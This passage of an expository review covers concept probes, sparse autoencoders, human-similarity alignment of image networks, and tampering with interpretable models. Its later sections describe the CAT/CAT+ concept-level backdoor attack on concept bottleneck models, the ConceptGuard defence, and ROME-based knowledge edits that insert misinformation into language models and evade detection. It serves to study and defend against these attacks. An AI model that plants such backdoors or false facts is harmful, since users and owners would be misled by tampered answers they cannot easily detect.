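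Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right on an average of 81% of new pictures and the false-positive probes on 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together.

Some of this similarity follows from the design, because the second probe learns from the first one's mistakes. The result still shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without representing its concept. This is partly because the activations had far more dimensions than there were training pictures, so many different boundaries could separate the two groups perfectly, and training did not require one based on horses alone.

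When removing a concept, the overlap between concept directions matters as much as accuracy. If the directions for "horse" and "field" have a cosine similarity of 0.62, subtracting 4 units along the "horse" direction also shifts the activations by about 2.5 units along the "field" direction. Removing "horse" from a network could therefore also remove much of its information about fields.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest other ways to check probes, such as testing them on difficult examples, comparing the parts of a picture that activate the direction with an outline of the object, or checking whether the result holds when the picture is changed. By these measures, probes that ignored an object's position or were trained using its location consistently matched the intended concepts better.

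They also cite a finding by Pahde and others (2025) that a direction computed as the difference between two average activations is less sensitive to noise than one taken from a fitted boundary. To see why this could matter, suppose a sticker adds $(2, 0)$ to the activations, while lighting makes all pictures vary strongly along $(1, 1)$. The best boundary ignores the lighting, so the direction perpendicular to it is close to $(1, -1)$. Subtracting along this direction removes only $(1, -1)$ of the sticker's contribution and leaves $(1, 1)$, which later layers could still use. The difference between the averages is $(2, 0)$, which is the sticker's whole contribution. But if the horses in the examples all stand in fields, the difference will also include the fields' contribution, and only better examples can fix that.

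### Features that differ between training runs

Sparse autoencoders don't need examples of the concept, but training one twice on the same data often produces different features. A person who has sorted the features of one autoencoder may have to start again with the next, which might not have a clean gender feature.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, attribute part of the problem to each feature having two vectors. The encoder vector $e_i$ detects the feature, and the decoder vector $d_i$ determines what the feature adds to the reconstructed activations. People who read the texts that activate a feature learn about $e_i$, but switching the feature off subtracts a multiple of $d_i$. If the two vectors point in unrelated directions, the edit may remove something other than what people read about.

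The product $e_i \cdot d_i$ measures the match. Many features had values near 1, but a considerable share were near 0. Features with higher values were more likely to reappear in another autoencoder (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret according to automated ratings (0.32).

Their remedy is to make the product exactly 1 for every feature. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$, from which the encoder vector follows:

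$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

If $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a_i = (1, 0)$, their dot product is 0.6. The formula adds $0.4\,d_i$ to $a_i$, which gives $e_i = (1.24, 0.32)$, so $e_i \cdot d_i = 0.744 + 0.256 = 1$.

With this change, separate training runs agreed more closely. In autoencoders with about 4,000 features, the share of features that never activated fell from roughly 20% to almost zero. The effect on removing gender cues, measured on the spurious correlation benchmark, depended on the language model. For Pythia 160M, the new autoencoders did better at every setting. For the larger Gemma 2 2B, ordinary autoencoders did slightly better when using up to about 110 features at a time, and the new ones did better beyond that.

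More consistent features may not be ones that people would recognise. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the concepts in advance. It gives each concept, such as "blond hair" or "standing", its own block of ten numbers, which must be zero for any prompt without that concept. Training on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 12 minutes.

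To change a character's hair from brown to blond, the researchers set one block to zero and filled in the other. They checked more than 50 images and all had the right hair colour, although other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. They point out that hair colour may be an easy case. The method also can't reveal a cue nobody has thought of, because someone has to list the concepts beforehand.

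### Concepts that return in later layers

Even if an edit correctly removes a concept from one layer, later layers may restore it. They can reconstruct the concept from any traces that remain, and in an image generator they can also get it from the prompt. For example, if the program deletes "horse" from the activations of one block, later blocks still receive the word "horse" from the prompt.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, removed objects from pictures made by a version of the image generator SDXL. The method ranks sparse autoencoder features by how much more they respond to the object than to other objects. It then looks for the smallest set of features that lets a classifier locate the object at least 95% as accurately as it does with all the features.

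To decide how strongly to suppress these features, Baker trained another classifier on the unprocessed activations. This classifier can also detect the object through features that the method did not select. The method uses the weakest suppression at which the classifier detects the object in no more than 5% of the places where it did before. If no allowed strength achieves this, the method uses the strongest one.

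Passing this check only means that the object is hard to detect in the edited block, so Baker also judged the removal on finished pictures, using 1,000 prompts that combined 20 objects with 50 artistic styles. Checking the pictures is a sensible precaution against concepts returning, but it does not measure how often later blocks are responsible when an object survives.

SHIFT has some protection against this problem because Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of their language model, so they could switch off the influential gender features they found in any layer. Even so, the edited classifier's answers matched the person's gender slightly more often than those of the classifier trained on balanced data.

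## Reshaping image representations with human similarity judgements

A network can recognise lizards, leaves and fruit correctly and still represent lizards as closer to some plants than to other animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found this in an image classifier in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, and attributed it to similar textures, colours and backgrounds. Correcting it requires changing the distances between concepts rather than deleting any of them, because the network needs them all.

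The researchers used millions of human similarity judgements to rearrange the activations of several image networks.

### The odd-one-out task

A participant looks at three pictures, called a triplet, and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The remaining two count as the most similar pair. Participants don't have to rate similarity on a scale, which different people might use differently. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) points out that the third picture also supplies a minimal context. A cat and a dog belong together next to a candelabra because they are both animals, but that isn't enough to pair them when the third picture is a wolf, which is also an animal.

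People don't always agree on which of three images is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the easy triplet of cat, dog and candelabra with the ambiguous one of knife, table and candelabra. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) goes further and notes that this task has no correct choice. A network can therefore be scored only on how often it matches people. Guessing would match 33% of individual choices, and because people disagree, even a perfect predictor could match only about 67%.

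The choices come from THINGS, a public dataset in which 12,340 people recruited online gave 4.7 million responses to pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged less than half a percent of them.

*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) tested whether networks could predict people's similarity judgements for six sets of pictures, including animals, fruits and furniture. The 2022 paper by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared many networks on the odd-one-out task. The training data and objective strongly affected how well a network agreed with people, while its size and design had almost no effect. Accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted agreement (a correlation of 0.099).

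The same researchers improved agreement with human judgements by applying one linear transformation to all of a network's activations. In a follow-up, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), they also tried a transformation that preserves each picture's nearest neighbours. It matched human judgements slightly less closely but worked better on other tasks.

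### From three similarities to a choice

Let $x_i$ be the network's activations for picture $i$, and let the similarity of two pictures be the dot product $S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. For a triplet $\{i, j, k\}$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair, and $k$ the odd one out, is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a triplet of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most networks pick the cat because they rely on background colour and texture. To see how this can happen, suppose the activations are just two numbers, the first for "mammal" and the second for a sandy background, and that the fox is (1, 2), the starfish (0, 2) and the cat (1, 0).

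| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 4 | 94% | 1 | 5% | 15% |
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 1 | 5% | 4 | 94% | 80% |
| Starfish and cat | Fox | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% | 5% |

The "after" columns show the result of a transformation that doubles the first number and halves the second, which turns the fox into (2, 1), the starfish into (0, 1) and the cat into (2, 0). The network now picks the starfish. It is also more certain than people are, if we suppose 80% of them would pick the starfish.

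To measure the mismatch, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the human probabilities $p$ with the network's probabilities $q$:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

In the example, it falls from about 2.05 to 0.10. The network's excess certainty keeps it from reaching zero. A loss based only on which picture people chose would reward the network for becoming even more certain.

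### Training a teacher and then its students

The method has three steps. First, the researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on pictures with accompanying text, and left its weights alone. They fitted a transformation $x' = Wx + b$ of its activations to the THINGS choices by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \sum_{\text{pairs}} p_s \log \frac{p_s}{q_s} + \lambda \lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert^2$$

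Here $n$ is the number of triplets, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. If $W$ were equal to $\bar{w} I$, it would scale every distance equally and leave each picture's neighbours unchanged. The second term keeps $W$ near $\bar{w} I$, so that fitting people's choices disturbs the existing arrangement as little as possible.

A single response shows what someone chose but not how sure they were. The probabilities $p_s$ therefore come from another statistical model, VICE, fitted to all the responses. VICE gives each object a position with some uncertainty. Averaging its predictions over 50 random draws of those positions gives a probability for each of the three choices.

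The transformed network, called the teacher, matched people on 61.7% of THINGS triplets, compared with 44.2% before.

In the second step, the teacher sorted about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters. The researchers then made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied probabilities for each triplet, and the researchers called the resulting dataset AligNet.

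Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This changes all of a student's weights, but a penalty on the distance from the old weights discourages large changes. The students included classifiers of three sizes, networks that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and one that had learned to write captions.

The researchers also trained two students directly on the millions of human choices in THINGS, without a teacher. These students' ability to learn ImageNet classes from one example nearly always fell below where it had started, and they even matched the THINGS choices less well than students trained on AligNet did. Lampinen and Greff attribute this to the small number of pictures in THINGS, which networks soon overfit. That may not be the whole reason, since AligNet kept most of its benefit for learning from few examples when the number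 of pictures or triplets was cut by a factor of 100. AligNet also differs from THINGS in how its triplets are chosen and in having probabilities as labels.

### How much of the signal comes from people

People supplied the 4.7 million THINGS responses, but no person judged the ten million triplets used to train the students. The students learned from simulated feedback, and human judgements influenced them only through the teacher's $W$ and $b$, which together contain about 1.3 million parameters.

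A student might therefore improve just by copying a stronger network. To check this, the researchers also trained students on labels from SigLIP without the transformation. The preprint of their paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), reports each student's results on Levels, a new set of human judgements about three kinds of image triplet. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine ones show three pictures from the same category, and boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five of the 473 participants judged each triplet, and a network scores when it matches the majority.

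Averaged over the seven students, the results were:

| Triplets | Before | Copying SigLIP | Copying the teacher | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

Copying SigLIP accounts for about 45% of the gain on coarse triplets and about two thirds of it on the other two kinds. The rest depends on the human choices. These matter most for coarse triplets, probably because THINGS has only one picture per object and so contains no comparisons between, say, two dogs of the same breed.

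The human judgements also made the students' results more alike. The largest classifier began at 35.5% on coarse triplets, barely better than guessing, and finished with the top score, 68.6%. DINOv2, trained without labels, began with the best score, 57.4%, which fell to 49.4% when it copied SigLIP and rose to 68.6% when it copied the teacher. One student, DINOv1, stayed at 62.9% on fine triplets.

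A network can score above the last column without judging similarity better than people do. If four of five participants pick the starfish, a network that also picks it scores 100% on that triplet. The human score is only 80%, because it compares each participant with the other four and the dissenter counts as a mismatch.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images. It scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets. On coarse triplets, this was lower than all seven students of the teacher. The researchers conclude that Gemini generally performs worse than their networks, but it outscored five of the seven students on fine triplets.

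Training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to that of people, who take longer over triplets they find hard. On coarse triplets, the correlations between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

A separate experiment looked at what the human choices had changed. The researchers took two versions of one classifier, one trained with the teacher and one with plain SigLIP, and found 200 pairs of same-category pictures on which they disagreed most. The SigLIP version seemed to separate pictures by style, for instance a colour photograph of a golf cart from a black-and-white one. When 49 people rated the pairs, their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the teacher version and −0.12 with those from the SigLIP version. But the researchers had told participants to ignore superficial visual features, which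 the SigLIP version appeared to use. The result shows that the human choices moved the network towards similarity of content, but not that people always prefer to judge by content.

### Learning from few examples and coping with unfamiliar pictures

To test whether the new distances were useful, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its activations, with one labelled picture per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy was 2.7 times as high as before. With ten pictures per class, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for the smallest of the three classifiers and 8.3 for the largest.

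Most of this improvement came from copying a strong network. Networks trained to copy the teacher did better than those trained to copy plain SigLIP in 80 of 110 comparisons, but the gap between them was much smaller than either group's improvement over the original networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the gap statistically significant, so the human choices also contributed.

Other tests used pictures unlike those in training. In the BREEDS benchmarks, for example, a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and has to recognise others. All the students improved, and on one of the four benchmarks some outperformed the teacher's original network. The researchers take this as a hint that the human choices mattered more here. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average and by 9.5 at most.

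The gains were smaller for blurred or noisy pictures (1.8 points) and for drawings and sculptures (1.4), and the SigLIP students became slightly worse on both. A newer version, SigLIP2, gained almost nothing on such tests and sometimes lost accuracy. Knowing that lizards belong with other animals helps little when a picture is too noisy for the lizard in it to be recognized.

A network trained on AligNet from random weights learned from the similarity judgements which broad groups things belong to, but too little about the differences within those groups. It came close to the other students on THINGS and two of the BREEDS benchmarks. When it had to learn ImageNet classes from one example each, it reached about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

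### Whose judgements count

The THINGS participants judged everyday objects, and the method uses their pooled choices as its target. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws a technical system should perhaps not copy. The Levels test did not draw on a broader sample, since its participants were all between 18 and 50, fluent in English and recruited through one website.

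Probabilities record some of the disagreement in people's responses but not its source. If 20% of responses differ from the rest, everyone may be a little unsure, or a fifth of the people may have a different concept. The two cases need different treatment, much as being unsure what shape a bird's beak is differs from disagreeing about what "dagger-shaped" means.

Pooling judgements across participants nearly erases the views of small groups of experts. Suppose people are asked to pick the odd one out from a whale, a shark and a cow. 95% of lay people pick the cow because the other two live in the sea, while every zoologist picks the shark because the other two are mammals. If zoologists make up 2% of the participants, the pooled probability for the cow is $0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 93\%$. A network trained on it would suit a children's picture search but not a zoologist.

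In medicine, the difference could be dangerous, because two skin lesions may look alike to most people when one is a melanoma and the other is harmless. A hospital could in principle fit a separate transformation to dermatologists' choices, since the first step does not change the large network. But it would need many judgements from dermatologists, whose time is expensive, and it would have to decide which ones to ask.

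Even one person's similarity judgements depend on the purpose. A bat goes with a bird if we group animals by whether they can fly, but with a mouse if we group them by what kind of animal they are. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that their networks give each pair of pictures the same similarity whatever the purpose.

The researchers also compared pictures within single categories, where agreement with people's ratings improved for animals and cars but not noticeably for fruits, furniture or vegetables. They suspect that THINGS has too few examples of these. The method might therefore fail to correct a model that represents a lime as too similar to a tennis ball.

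### Why a person cannot use it to fix one concept

A radiologist who rejects a model's prediction of a bone spur changes one number with a known meaning. But the judgement that a lime is more like a lemon than like a tennis ball could reflect that both are fruit, both are sour or both grow on trees, and training may adjust the network in line with any of these. A single judgement among 4.7 million would also have almost no effect.

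Giving that answer more weight would also affect images other than limes. In the fox example, the transformation halved the activation for a sandy background in every picture. Two photographs of an empty beach, each with activations (0, 2), had a similarity of 4 before and have a similarity of 1 afterwards. This would make searches for pictures of beaches worse, although no one had reported a problem with them. Training the students spreads the change further because it adjusts all their weights, and they have no separate entry for "lime" that a person could inspect or restore.

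## Tampering with concept-based models

Tampering means changing a model's concepts or knowledge maliciously or without authorisation. A person can inspect, correct and restore the entries in the Neural Concept Binder's table, but an intruder can read them just as easily. Readable concepts might make tampering easier to carry out, easier to detect, or both.

To make an ordinary skin-lesion model miss melanomas, an attacker would have to work out which of millions of weights to change, but in a concept bottleneck model they could start with the concept labeled "irregular border". Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, adds that the attacker has only a few hundred concepts to search, compared with thousands of unnamed activations, and that the resulting errors can look clinically plausible.

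The same concept labels can also help the model's owner detect tampering. If the model reports a curved beak and the photograph shows a straight one, something is wrong. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that visible mismatches like this could make backdoors much easier to discover in a concept bottleneck model than in a network explained with heat maps. The owner can also compare the current concepts with a saved copy.

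*Neural Concept Binder* warns that a malicious user could manipulate the model's concepts, but says that people can trace such changes and limit the harm by inspecting the concepts. The paper does not test this. Its experiments do show that even well-meant edits can do damage, as GPT-4's revisions sometimes did in the Sudoku tests.

### What an intruder can reach

The damage an intruder can do and the evidence left behind both depend on what the intruder can change. The table covers four cases. Its entries are inferred from how the models work, not measured.

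| Access | What a change affects | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | That answer only | None in the model, though a log may record it |
| The stored concept table | Every later input that matches a changed entry | Entries that differ from a saved copy |
| The training labels | All models trained on them afterwards | Wrong labels, if the owner keeps the data |
| The weights | Potentially every later prediction | Numbers that differ from a saved copy |

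If someone changed "bone spur" to 0 for one patient, a hospital that didn't log interventions would have no way to find out later.

Changed weights are easy to detect but usually hard to interpret. They are easier to interpret in the last part of some concept bottleneck models, where each weight belongs to a named concept. In the invented formula for arthritis severity given earlier, bone spurs had a weight of 0.4. If an intruder set it to 0, the owner could see that spurs no longer affected the score. But the intruder could instead alter the layers that detect spurs, where individual weights don't correspond to named concepts. Legitimate retraining also changes most of the weights, so the owner would learn little about tampering by comparing a retrained model with the old copy.

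### One altered symbol

The Binder gives each new object the symbol of the nearest stored encoding. In the invented colour table from earlier, an intruder changes one symbol after someone has merged the two purples into symbol 9.

| Stored encoding | Colour a person sees | Symbol in the saved copy | Symbol now |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | Purple | 9 | 9 |
| (3, 4) | Purple | 9 | 6 |
| (3.5, 3) | Blue | 6 | 6 |

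A new purple object at (2.8, 3.9) is closest to the second entry, so the system now labels it blue. Another at (1.2, 4.1) is closest to the first entry and is still labeled purple, so testing the system with that object would not reveal the tampering.

A program that compares the two versions finds the changed row immediately, and it could compare two files of unreadable weights just as well. The readable table helps the owner correct the row, because they can look at the stored example, see a purple object filed under blue and change the symbol back.

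Without a saved copy, the owner would have to spot the purple object among the examples of blue. That is easy with three entries but much harder in a full-sized table.

The comparison would also have flagged the legitimate merge of the two purples, so the owner needs a record of approved changes. An intruder who also replaces the saved copy leaves no difference to find, a problem that signed model files are meant to address. Someone with access to the encoder could leave the table unchanged and retrain the encoder to place purple objects near (3.5, 3). The two tables would then match, but the system would call purple objects blue.

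### A backdoor planted through the training labels

*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAT, a concept-level backdoor attack on concept bottleneck models that tampers with the training labels. The attacker can see all the training data and alter a limited share of it, but does not need to touch the model. The altered examples pair a particular pattern of concept values with a class the attacker has chosen. A model trained on them learns to predict that class when the pattern appears and otherwise behaves almost normally. A second version, CAT+, chooses the pattern more carefully.

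The researchers used the bird photographs, with 116 attributes, and 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animals, with 85 attributes. The pattern covered 20 of the bird attributes and 17 of the animal attributes. The success rate is the share of test pictures from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class when the pattern was present. Before the attack, the models correctly classified 80.70% of the birds and 84.68% of the animals.

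| Data | Examples altered | Ordinary accuracy, CAT | Success, CAT | Ordinary accuracy, CAT+ | Success, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 80.39% | 24.36% | 80.26% | 77.65% |
| Birds | 5% | 78.22% | 35.90% | 78.82% | 87.51% |
| Birds | 10% | 75.03% | 59.28% | 75.53% | 93.01% |
| Animals | 2% | 83.00% | 31.43% | 82.87% | 25.32% |
| Animals | 5% | 80.87% | 50.03% | 80.62% | 45.37% |
| Animals | 10% | 76.13% | 64.80% | 76.99% | 65.32% |

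Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on the bird dataset when 2% of the examples were altered, and by five to nine points across the two datasets when 10% were. An owner might notice the larger loss, but only if they knew how accurate an untampered model would be.

The bird results in the table are all for one target species. Lai and colleagues also tried 50 target species with 10% of the examples altered. The success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, and the species in the table had the second-highest rate. Averaged over all 50, CAT succeeded 31% of the time and CAT+ 34%, so choosing the pattern more carefully helped much less on average than it did for the species in the table.

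The tests also made the backdoor easier to trigger. The researchers wrote the pattern directly into the predicted concept values, which they describe as a controlled setup. A real attacker would normally have to alter a photograph so that the concept predictor produced the whole pattern, and the researchers present this as an open problem. The success rates therefore show that the second part of the model, $f$, can learn the backdoor, but not that anyone can trigger it by altering a photograph. An attacker who could write to the concept values directly might not need a backdoor, because ordinary interventions also change the model's answers.

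### Could the owner have noticed?

Three computer-vision experts each examined 60 sets of bird attributes, half of which contained the pattern, and tried to pick out the altered ones. They were right 52%, 48% and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their F1 scores of 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061 exaggerate the differences between them. The first expert flagged 59 of the 60 sets, and flagging all of them would have scored 0.667. The third flagged only three. GPT-4's vision model was right between 43% and 48% of the time across three runs.

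This is weak evidence against the defender's case, because the instructions told the experts not to rely on the photographs or class labels, while the argument in *Birds look like cars* depends on comparing the concepts with the picture. One expert did report looking at how the concepts related to the images, and complained that many of the ordinary labels were wrong too. Tampering is harder to find when annotators make many honest mistakes.

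An existing detection tool, Neural Cleanse, also failed. For each class, it searches for a small image change that would push other pictures into that class, and it flags classes with unusual results. In one test, it flagged two bird species, neither of which was the target. It may have failed because it searches for changes to the image, while the trigger was a pattern of concept values. A similar search over the 116 concept values might work better, and the short list of concepts that helps an attacker would also help with that search.

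Simply counting the labels in each class might have exposed the attack, although this is again an inference. With 200 species, an average species makes up 0.5% of the bird photographs. Moving another 2% of the training examples into one species makes it about five times its usual size, and moving 10% makes it about 21 times. An attacker could avoid changing the class sizes by altering only examples already in the target class. Lai and colleagues define such an attack but concentrate on the version that changes the class labels.

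The way the labels are prepared also affects how easy tampering is to spot. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so an example with 20 altered values would stand out from the rest of its species. Lai and colleagues kept the differences between individual birds, which made the altered examples harder to spot.

### ConceptGuard and its guarantee

Some of the same researchers then designed a defence called ConceptGuard, described in *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It groups concepts with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. If all the concepts in the attacker's pattern belong to one group, only that group's classifier can learn the pattern, and the others outvote it. The names therefore help the defender here, although random groups might also work. The researchers leave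 other ways of grouping to later work.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let $N_y$ be the number of votes for the winning class $y$, and $N_l$ the number for another class $l$. Each concept belongs to one group, so changing it can affect at most one vote. In the worst case, the winner loses that vote and its closest rival gains it, which narrows the lead by two. The answer stays the same if the number of concepts in the pattern is at most

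$$\frac{N_y - \max_{l \neq y}\big(N_l + \mathbb{1}[y > l]\big)}{2}$$

Ties go to the class with the lower number, so $\mathbb{1}[y > l]$ is 1 when the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The researchers used four groups for the birds. If all four classifiers vote for species 50, the formula gives $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$, so the guarantee covers a pattern of one concept, but the tested pattern had 20. With six groups for the animals, the guarantee can cover at most three concepts, and the tested pattern had 17.

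The proof also treats a classifier as unaffected if its group contains none of the altered concepts. But the attack also gives the altered examples wrong class labels, and every classifier trains on those labels. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore seems to hold only relative to a model trained on the same wrong labels, not one trained on clean data.

The defence nevertheless worked fairly well against patterns far larger than the guarantee covers. These are the success rates with 5% of the examples altered:

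| Data and attack | Without ConceptGuard | With ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, CAT | 44.66% | 11.55% |
| Birds, CAT+ | 89.68% | 17.16% |
| Animals, CAT | 48.24% | 13.68% |
| Animals, CAT+ | 63.81% | 9.24% |

Ordinary accuracy on the birds stayed within one percentage point of the undefended model's. But the protection depended on the settings. With a pattern of 23 bird concepts and 2% of the examples altered, CAT succeeded slightly more often with the defence (23.28%) than without it (20.42%). On the animals, changing the number of groups from six to five raised the success rate of CAT+ from 9.24% to 67.54%, which is higher than with no defence. An owner has to choose the number of groups without knowing which attack to expect.

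Lai and colleagues note that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, and warn that similar names may be a poor guide to related concepts in specialised fields. Grouping probably also makes corrections weaker. If a radiologist corrects "bone spur", only the classifier whose group contains that concept can change its vote, and the others may outvote the correction just as they would outvote a backdoor.

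### Attacks through the picture

An attacker with no access to the model or its training data can still alter the input image. Sinha and Zhang describe a 2023 study of attacks that remove a concept from those the model reports, add one, or do both with several concepts at once, without changing the final answer. Such an attack could give a clinician false reasons for an unchanged diagnosis. People can catch this only if they compare the reported concepts with the image and can still see what it shows.

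Using 15 bird species and 312 attributes, Sridhar measured how far the concept values must move before the model's answer changes. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the average distance was 0.46. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances. It reportedly raised the average to more than 4,200 and reduced accuracy by only 2.2%.

The second figure is too large to be a real distance to another answer. The concept values lie between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values are at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. If the model gives two photographs different answers, replacing one photograph's values with the other's changes the answer. A model that still tells 15 species apart must therefore have an average distance below 17.7.

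The aim itself involves a trade-off. A model whose answer hardly responds to false concept values will hardly respond to true corrections either.

### Readable and opaque models side by side

Earlier studies disagree about whether concept bottlenecks make a model more robust. One found that bottlenecks improved accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, and another found that the concepts were easy to disturb. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what the researchers altered and what they measured.

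Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a concept-based one built on the same underlying network. They used an image generator to produce altered pictures, either by slightly changing the generator's numerical input or by switching named concepts on and off before it produced the picture. On the bird images, the concept-based model changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every strength of alteration, but only the difference with five switched concepts was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, both models almost always kept their answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept bottleneck changes where a model is sensitive but does not make it generally more or less robust.

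This is the closest comparison, but it concerns altered pictures. No published study seems to have given attackers equal access to the stored contents, labels or weights of a readable model and an opaque one, then compared both the damage and how often the owners noticed. The CAT experiments did not include an opaque model, so they can't show whether readable concepts made the attack easier, and backdoors also work on ordinary networks.

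Attackers can use readable concepts even against models that are not concept-based. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an attack on models that process both images and text. The attacker adds a concept layer during training and manipulates its values to plant the backdoor. The finished model has its original architecture, so its owner has no concept layer to inspect.

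## Malicious edits to the knowledge stored in language models

A person can look through and correct the Neural Concept Binder's table of concepts, but a language model has no such table of facts. A model trained on older text may still name Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, and retraining it to fix one answer would be far too expensive. A knowledge edit is a targeted change to the model's answer about a chosen fact, here from Scholz to Friedrich Merz. The same technique can make a model give a false answer.

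### Changing one fact in the weights

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Germany", "chancellor" and "Olaf Scholz". An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Locate-then-edit methods find the weights that seem to hold the fact and change only those. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that ROME, a method from 2022, treats part of one layer as a memory that returns a value for a matching key. ROME edits a fact by installing a new value for one key. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers.

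ROME changes a single weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + u v^T$$

For an input $x$, the new matrix adds $u\,(v \cdot x)$ to the old output. If $x$ is perpendicular to $v$, the output doesn't change. Ideally, activations for the chosen subject have a large component along $v$, while those for other subjects have a small one.

Other methods do not change the original weights. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, and memory-based methods store it separately and use it for related questions.

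*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines the three usual tests of an edit. Efficacy means the model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalisation means it also gives that answer to rephrased versions of the question. Specificity, or locality, means its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. In *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that ROME scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalisation on one dataset with the language model GPT2-XL.

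Such scores probably overstate how well the methods work. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that researchers often test each edit on a fresh copy of the model, whereas a model in use accumulates edits. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites a study in which edits succeeded less often when tested with natural questions and free-form answers. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that edits may exploit a shortcut, so that the model outputs a certain name in the right place without any real change in meaning. One check is to ask the edited model whether the new statement is true or false.

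Specificity, which keeps a correction from altering the rest of the model, also makes a malicious edit harder to detect. If someone has changed one fact out of a million and the owner checks 10,000 at random, the chance that the sample includes the changed fact is 1%.

### False facts and biased sentences

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to insert misinformation into five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some false statements concerned everyday subjects ("Vaccines contain microchips"), and others used rare technical terms ("Osteoblasts impede myelination"). The researchers also measured portability, or how often a model gives the false answer when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

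The table shows how often models gave the false answer after a ROME edit. Before editing, Llama3-8b did so at most 10% of the time on any of these tests.

| Test | Everyday, Llama3-8b | Everyday, average of five models | Technical, Llama3-8b | Technical, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 90% | 74% | 52% | 65% |
| Generalisation | 70% | 49% | 47% | 48% |
| Portability | 72% | 50% | 29% | 16% |

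Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday misinformation is easier to insert than technical misinformation. With ROME, most of the average difference was in portability. The edited models repeated technical falsehoods almost as readily as everyday ones, but usually stopped when the question used a different name for the subject.

In-context editing often scored higher than ROME, but it does not alter the model. An attacker would therefore need to control the prompt every time someone asked a question.

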